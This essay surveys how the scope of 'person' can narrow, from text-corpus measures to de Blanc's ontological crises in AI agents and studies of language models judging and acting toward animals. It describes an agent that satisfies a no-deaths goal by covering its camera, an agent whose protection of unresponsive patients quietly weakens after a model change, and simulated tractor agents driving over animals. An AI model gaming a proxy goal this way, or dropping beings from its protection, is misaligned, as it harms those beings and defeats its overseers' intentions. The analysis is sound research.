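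Camboim de Sá and colleagues unintentionally provide another example. To demonstrate their definitions, they compared two collections of text, one from 1993 and one from about 2013, in which people had labelled each word with its dictionary sense. About 35 per cent of the uses of "heart" referred to the organ in the first collection, and none did in the second. By their definition "heart" had narrowed from five senses to three, although people in 2013 still called the organ a heart. They warn that the collections are too small to support conclusions about history.

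### More contexts, fewer persons

Even with a perfectly balanced collection and a program that made no mistakes, researchers would be measuring the variety of a word's contexts, not the set of beings it covers. Camboim de Sá and colleagues count a word as narrower when it has fewer senses. "Coach" narrowed in this way, but it still covers every football coach. Conversely, "person" may keep all its senses when a society stops counting newborns as persons.

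The two can even move in opposite directions, as in this invented case:

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of "person" in law, medicine, sport and advertising | 70/20/5/5% | 25/25/25/25% |
| Entropy on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Beings that writers count as persons | 90 | 80 |

Because advertisers and sports reporters have taken up the word "person", a researcher who relied on entropy would report that it had broadened, even though it no longer covers ten beings it once did. Conversely, if writers came to prefer "people" everywhere except in legal documents, the contexts of "persons" would become much less varied, though the law might still cover exactly the same individuals.

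BERT computes its vectors only from the words of a passage, so the vectors stay the same when a word's scope narrows but the wording doesn't change. The sentence "no person may be killed" gets the same vector whether its author counts 90 beings as persons or 80. Likewise, "all men are created equal" would have the same vector in a copy of the Declaration from 1776 and in one from 1857, although Taney and Curtis disagreed about whom it included.

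A public argument about a word's scope can also increase the variety of contexts in which the word appears. If philosophers start to dispute whether newborns are persons, "person" will appear in new kinds of sentence, and the measures will show broadening while some writers are excluding newborns. Camboim de Sá and colleagues note that negation and irony easily mislead methods that count neighbouring words. For example, "a newborn is a person" and "a newborn is not a person" differ by only one word.

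### Who comes to mind as a "person"

Large bodies of text are better suited to finding a word's default, the kind of member people have in mind when nothing more specific is said. In *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022) looked for the default of "person" and "people". According to Scientific American, they used more than 630 billion words from nearly three billion web pages. Words such as "people" and "individual" were closer in use to words for men, such as "he" and "male", than to words for women.

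In two further comparisons, common words for what people are like and more than 250 verbs for what people do, such as "smile" and "threaten", were also closer in use to words for men.

This doesn't show that the people who wrote these pages exclude women from "person". Most of them would surely say that a woman is a person, just as people who picture a robin when they hear "bird" still call a penguin a bird. Some of the closeness may also come from the older habit of writing "he" for a person of either sex, which puts "he" and "person" in similar sentences.

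A default can still affect who gets protection when a rule is unclear. Someone who pictures men when he reads "qualified persons" may not think of women, and before 1929 Canadian governments had never appointed a woman to the Senate. Bailey and colleagues studied text from one period, so their results don't show whether the default has strengthened or weakened. Repeating the comparison for each decade could show that. It might also give early warning of a narrowing if members far from the default lose protection first, though nobody seems to have shown that they do.

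### Tracking approval and blame

To measure moral attitudes in text, Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2019), in *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, started from lists of words that psychologists associate with virtue and vice. They averaged the vectors of each list for every decade and measured how far a word such as "slavery" lay from each average. The probability that the word belongs to a class is proportional to exp(−distance), so it falls as the distance grows. For example, if a word is 1 unit from the virtue average and 1.5 units from the vice average, the probability of virtue is 0.368/(0.368 + 0.223), or about 62 per cent.

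To test the method, the researchers removed one word at a time from the lists and had the program classify it. Using vectors from Google's collection of digitised books, the program correctly distinguished virtue from vice 90 per cent of the time and moral words from morally neutral ones 84 per cent of the time. Between 1800 and 2000, the word "slavery" moved steadily from near the border between virtue and vice towards vice, with a drop around the American Civil War.

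This is evidence that writers came to condemn slavery. It does not show that they came to count enslaved people as persons, since someone can oppose slavery because it undercuts the wages of free workers. To study the status of the people themselves, one would have to track the words for them. Even then, rising moral relevance doesn't mean that a group has gained moral status, because in this method a word is morally relevant if it resembles moral vocabulary of any kind, including the vocabulary of contempt. "Jew" was among the ten words that moved fastest towards moral relevance over the two centuries, but the program matched it with the moral category of degradation, a result that antisemitic writing could produce.

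Attitudes also vary with the subject under discussion. *An unsupervised framework for tracing textual sources of moral change* (Ramezani, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) compared programs' ratings with people's judgements of tweets about 53 frequently mentioned people, groups and concepts. On whether the attitude was positive or negative, the correlation with human judgements was 0.81 for a program that took the topic into account and 0.64 for one that ignored it. The United States, for instance, was portrayed negatively overall but more favourably in tweets about an election. If newspapers cover more elections in one decade than in the next, attitudes may seem to worsen even though only the news has changed.

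Ramezani and colleagues also look for the source of a change in attitude by removing one topic at a time and checking whether the attitude returns to its earlier level. Researchers could do the same with "person". If the apparent narrowing disappears when they leave out insurance contracts, those contracts were its source.

### Labelling who the text is about

To find out whom a word covers, researchers need to know which being each passage is about and how the writer classifies it. They could collect passages that mention beings such as newborns, unconscious patients and chimpanzees, including passages that never use "person". For each passage, readers would record the kind of being, whether the writer treats it as a person, what protection the writer thinks it should have, and the type of text. The kinds of being could match the fixed cases in a survey, so that the survey's first round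 continues the historical results.

Some of the best evidence would come from passages where the writer isn't discussing personhood. If a fire kills three adults and a newborn, a reporter who writes "three persons died" has left the newborn out of the count, while one who writes "four persons died" has included it. A program that compares the words around "persons" would treat the two reports as almost identical.

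Labels would also let researchers separate a change of view from a change in the mix of texts. Suppose they find 200 passages in each period that take a position on newborns:

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Legal texts that count newborns as persons | 135 of 150 | 45 of 50 |
| Philosophical texts that count newborns as persons | 25 of 50 | 75 of 150 |
| All texts | 160 of 200 (80%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |

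The overall figure falls by 20 percentage points because the later collection contains more philosophy. The figure stays at 90 per cent for lawyers and 50 per cent for philosophers. Without labels for the type of text, the fall would look like a substantial narrowing.

Labelling takes time, and readers will disagree. When Giulianelli and colleagues asked people to rate how similar two uses of a word were, the average correlation between raters was 0.59. Readers may find it even harder to agree on whether a writer in 1926 regarded an unconscious patient as a person. At least two people should label each passage without knowing its date, since a reader who expects a narrowing may see one that isn't there. A language model could label far more passages, but it might apply present-day ideas of personhood to old texts, so researchers would have to check its labels against historians' labels for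 every period.

Even good labels cover only text that people wrote and libraries kept. Landowners in Virginia left far more text than the people they enslaved, and newborns left none. Some beings are also hardly mentioned in what others wrote. If a researcher finds only four passages from the 1920s about patients who never regained consciousness, she has too few to calculate a trend, though she can quote them all.

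## How an artificial agent could keep a value and lose its scope

An AI system that follows a rule about persons has to determine which beings count as persons, as does a language model that labels old texts. If the system's model of the world changes, the system may protect fewer beings than before, even if its designers leave the rule unchanged.

### Goals that outlive their concepts

To plan, an artificial agent needs a model of its surroundings, or ontology, which lists the things that exist and the states they can be in. Its designers can express its goal as a utility function, which scores each state by how desirable it is. If the agent adopts a more accurate model, the states it scored may not appear in it. Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). His example is an agent that must keep a region of space at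 a certain temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal may not refer to anything in the new model.

Designers could avoid the problem by stating the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which exist in every model. De Blanc rejected this because designers care about the world, and the readings are only a proxy that the agent might manipulate. For example, an agent with the goal of seeing no deaths could achieve it by covering its camera.

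He proposed translating the utilities from the old model into the new one:

1. Describe each model as a finite list of states. For each action, a matrix T gives the probability of moving from one state to another. A matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state.
2. Look for a map φ from new states to old ones. If a new state resembles several old ones, φ divides it between them by probability. A second map, ψ, goes from old states to new ones.
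3. Test the maps by prediction. Translate a new state into the old model, apply an action there and translate the result back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. Do the same in the other direction, and compare the sensor readings too.
4. Adjust both maps until the total mismatch is as small as possible.
5. Give each new state the average utility of the old states that φ assigns to it, weighted by their probabilities.

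With 0 for the old model, 1 for the new one and x for an action, the mismatch is:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), added up over the columns of the matrices. It is 0 when the translated probabilities, q, equal the model's own, p. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra factor in the two sensor terms that doesn't fit the sizes of the matrices. The version here follows his explanation in words.)

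### A corridor with an extra square

De Blanc tried the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares, can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns there are five squares. The third column of the table shows the utilities under the best map from ten runs. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, standing in the third of the original four squares.

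| New square | Matching old square | Goal: right end | Goal: old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent still goes to the right end, as most people would expect. But this goal is easy to translate because the agent can see when it gets there.

In the old corridor, the third square from the left was also one step from the right end. In the longer corridor, these descriptions fit different squares. The map gives full value to square 4 and half to square 3, but the original goal doesn't determine which description mattered.

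The match is also imperfect. Moving right from new square 2 takes the agent to square 3, but the translated prediction gives square 3 a 28 per cent chance and square 4 a 72 per cent chance. The old corridor takes three steps to cross and the new one takes four, so the translation must get at least one move wrong.

De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models. The method assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same. His search also found several solutions that small adjustments couldn't improve. Even a perfect search would only find maps that predict well. If two states lead to the same events and sensor readings but only one involves pain, the method can't tell them apart.

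### When the new model has no persons in it

Suppose an agent's goal is to prevent the deaths of persons. Its old model contains healthy adults, whom it labels "persons", and furniture, which it labels "objects". Its new model describes only physical processes, such as chemical reactions and electrical signals. To keep its goal, the agent has to work out which processes are persons.

An artificial agent could identify persons by looking for living human bodies, for processes that can feel, or for processes that can plan and deal fairly with others. All three mappings count every adult in the old model as a person and every chair as a non-person. They give different results for a newborn, a permanently unconscious patient and the non-sentient AI systems in *Artificial Persons*.

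De Blanc's test would select whichever mapping predicted best, which could be bad for the patient. In the old model, persons walk about and answer questions while objects stay where they are, so an unresponsive patient may be easier to predict as an object. Suppose φ makes him 10 per cent person and 90 per cent object. If a person's death has a utility of −1 and an object's destruction 0, his death counts as −0.1. His protection has weakened, and the agent would let nine such patients die to save one healthy adult. If the agent instead gives each process its most likely label, he is an object and the scope of "person" has narrowed. The goal is still worded "prevent the deaths of persons" in both cases.

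That 10 per cent measures how much the patient behaves like the persons in the old model, not the probability that he has a person's moral status. An agent that confused the two would treat a paralysed but conscious patient as mostly an object.

Testers might miss the change, because the agent would treat clear cases, such as healthy adults and furniture, as it did before. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* warns that such changes could go undetected until they cause harm. In Isaac Asimov's fiction, robots on the planet Solaria are forbidden to injure human beings, but they count only people with a Solarian accent as human, so they can harm everyone else.

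A word whose scope widens can also leave humans unprotected. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli asks whom "us" refers to in the warning that AI may kill us all, and why it could not include AI systems. If an agent with the goal "make sure that we survive" counted AI systems among "us", it could achieve its goal even if every human died. A rule against killing any person is safer in this respect because it protects each member of the group, not only the group as a whole.

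An agent might never have an ontological crisis if its designers wrote its beliefs and its goal in the same fixed terms. It would have to fit everything it observed into those terms, however badly they suited the world. Language models instead learn concepts and moral judgements together, from text and later training, and nobody writes a utility function over persons for them. They may also lack a single settled moral view. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that they can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives. De Blanc's method therefore doesn't describe how they work, but researchers can still observe how they apply moral categories.

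### What language models say about animals

The best evidence concerns animals. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models the same 1,003 statements. In one statement, a user loves a new leather jacket made from pig skin. The models classified each statement as speciesist or not and, separately, as morally wrong or not. On average, they classed 86 per cent as speciesist but only 34 per cent as wrong. So a model can identify a statement as treating animals as lesser beings without classing it as wrong.

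Because the statements stayed the same, we can compare versions. Claude 3.5, 3.7 and 4 Sonnet judged 30, 19 and 21 per cent of them wrong. The share fell by about six percentage points with each of three Gemini versions, while three Llama models gave 31, 52 and 42 per cent. Repeated runs of one model usually differed by only about a point, so chance doesn't explain these gaps. But newer models may just have become less willing to criticise users, for example over a jacket, and we would learn little from that about how they regard pigs. Testing the same versions on statements about wrongs to humans would help separate the two explanations.

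The answers also depended on which facts were in the question. Jotautaitė and colleagues asked seven models whom to rescue from two sinking boats, and the models nearly always chose one human over as many as 100 dogs or pigs. In another set of dilemmas, a human and a chimpanzee with stated cognitive capacities needed the same medicine. When the capacities were equal, all seven models had no preference. When the chimpanzee's was higher, five chose the chimpanzee. The 296 people who had answered these questions in an earlier study favoured the human every time.

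One explanation is that the models value cognitive capacity and assume humans have more of it than dogs. If so, they apply the same criterion to the boats and the medicine. But the medicine questions stressed capacity, and Jotautaitė and colleagues point out that models might give weight to an irrelevant trait if a question stressed it as much. Most of the models also favoured the more capable of two humans, more strongly than people did. People with severe cognitive disabilities would be at risk if a hospital relied on such a model to decide who gets treatment.

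### How models act towards animals

A model's answers may not predict what it does. In *HarvestBench* (2026), Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues had nine models drive tractors in a simulated harvest. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without using extra fuel, go round it, usually for two units of fuel, or leave the pasture for more. In one version of the instructions, the crew's score depended partly on its morality, which the researchers didn't define. The other version didn't mention morality. The table shows how often five of the models drove over what was in front of them.

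| Model | Animals, morality scored | Hay bales, morality scored | Animals, morality not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 70% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 1% | 84.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 95% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 99% | 98.8% |

The models almost never hit rocks, which damaged the tractor, so the deaths weren't driving errors. When Haiku was told that morality counted, it called a pig "a living creature" in its reasoning. Without that instruction, it called a pig in the same place "just an obstacle that gets flattened for free". It identified the pig both times, but treated that as a reason to go round only when it had the instruction.

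Sparing an animal is also weak evidence of moral concern. GPT-5.6 Sol went around nearly all the hay bales too, to avoid damaging them. Haiku's results are more informative because it spared animals but flattened bales.

Other parts of the instructions affected how many animals the models drove over, even when the moral sentence stayed the same. When the instructions included four extra points about how the tractor worked, none mentioning animals, Claude Sonnet 5 drove over about 18 per cent of animals instead of 3, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 39 per cent instead of 4. Filler of the same length had no such effect. Someone who checked only the moral instruction would have missed the cause. The animals were simulated, though, and a model might be more careful with a real tractor.

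All nine models drove over wild animals more often than farmed ones. Jotautaitė and colleagues had found an apparently opposite pattern in writing. Four models usually continued sentences about killing or eating pigs, cows and chickens without objecting, but refused 95 per cent of the time when the animals were cats, dogs or dolphins. The comparison is loose, because the wild animals on the farm included boars and opossums, and the models were mostly different. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) made a closer comparison by giving four models matching items as multiple-choice questions and as tasks to carry out. The same model showed very different priorities in the two formats, though the items covered values in general, not the scope of "person".

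A second test of behaviour, *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026), had ten models book outings for users who didn't mention animal welfare. Choosing at random would have avoided animal exploitation 65 per cent of the time. The best model avoided it 64.7 per cent of the time and the worst 19 per cent. The researchers had made a harmful outing the closest match to each request, so low scores partly reflect obedience to the user. When the instructions described a travel company that cared about "the people, animals, and places" involved, scores rose by 17 to 77 points.

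The models did not always protect the same kinds of animal equally. On average, they avoided the harmful option in 83 per cent of bookings for a dolphin swim in Hawaii but in only 1 per cent for a marine park in Orlando. They tended to avoid activities whose public coverage focused more on welfare, although 13 scenarios are too few to establish why.

### Training and the missing comparison

Training can change which beings a model treats as having minds or deserving moral consideration. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) reports that steering models to claim consciousness, or removing their safety training, changed which beings they credited with minds. The study doesn't show how this affects the models' decisions about those beings. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) reports that models trained on text claiming consciousness also began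 to claim moral consideration for themselves, which the text had not mentioned. The effect was largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in two other models. These claims show how training changed the models' answers, but they don't settle whether the models have moral status.

A model's size may also matter. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 75 model configurations on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, and found that larger models came closer to human preferences. But human preferences can be wrong, and comparing models of different sizes doesn't show how one model changes as it is updated.

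No published study seems to have tested successive versions of a model on the same cases to see which beings they classify as persons. *MORU a benchmark for generalized moral compassion* covers some of the relevant beings, including digital minds and vulnerable humans, so researchers could start from its scenarios. They would need to pair each question with a task in which protecting the being means giving something up, and repeat both under several sets of instructions. Researchers can't put new questions to the people of 1926, but they could write cases today and test model versions from several years ago if working copies still exist.
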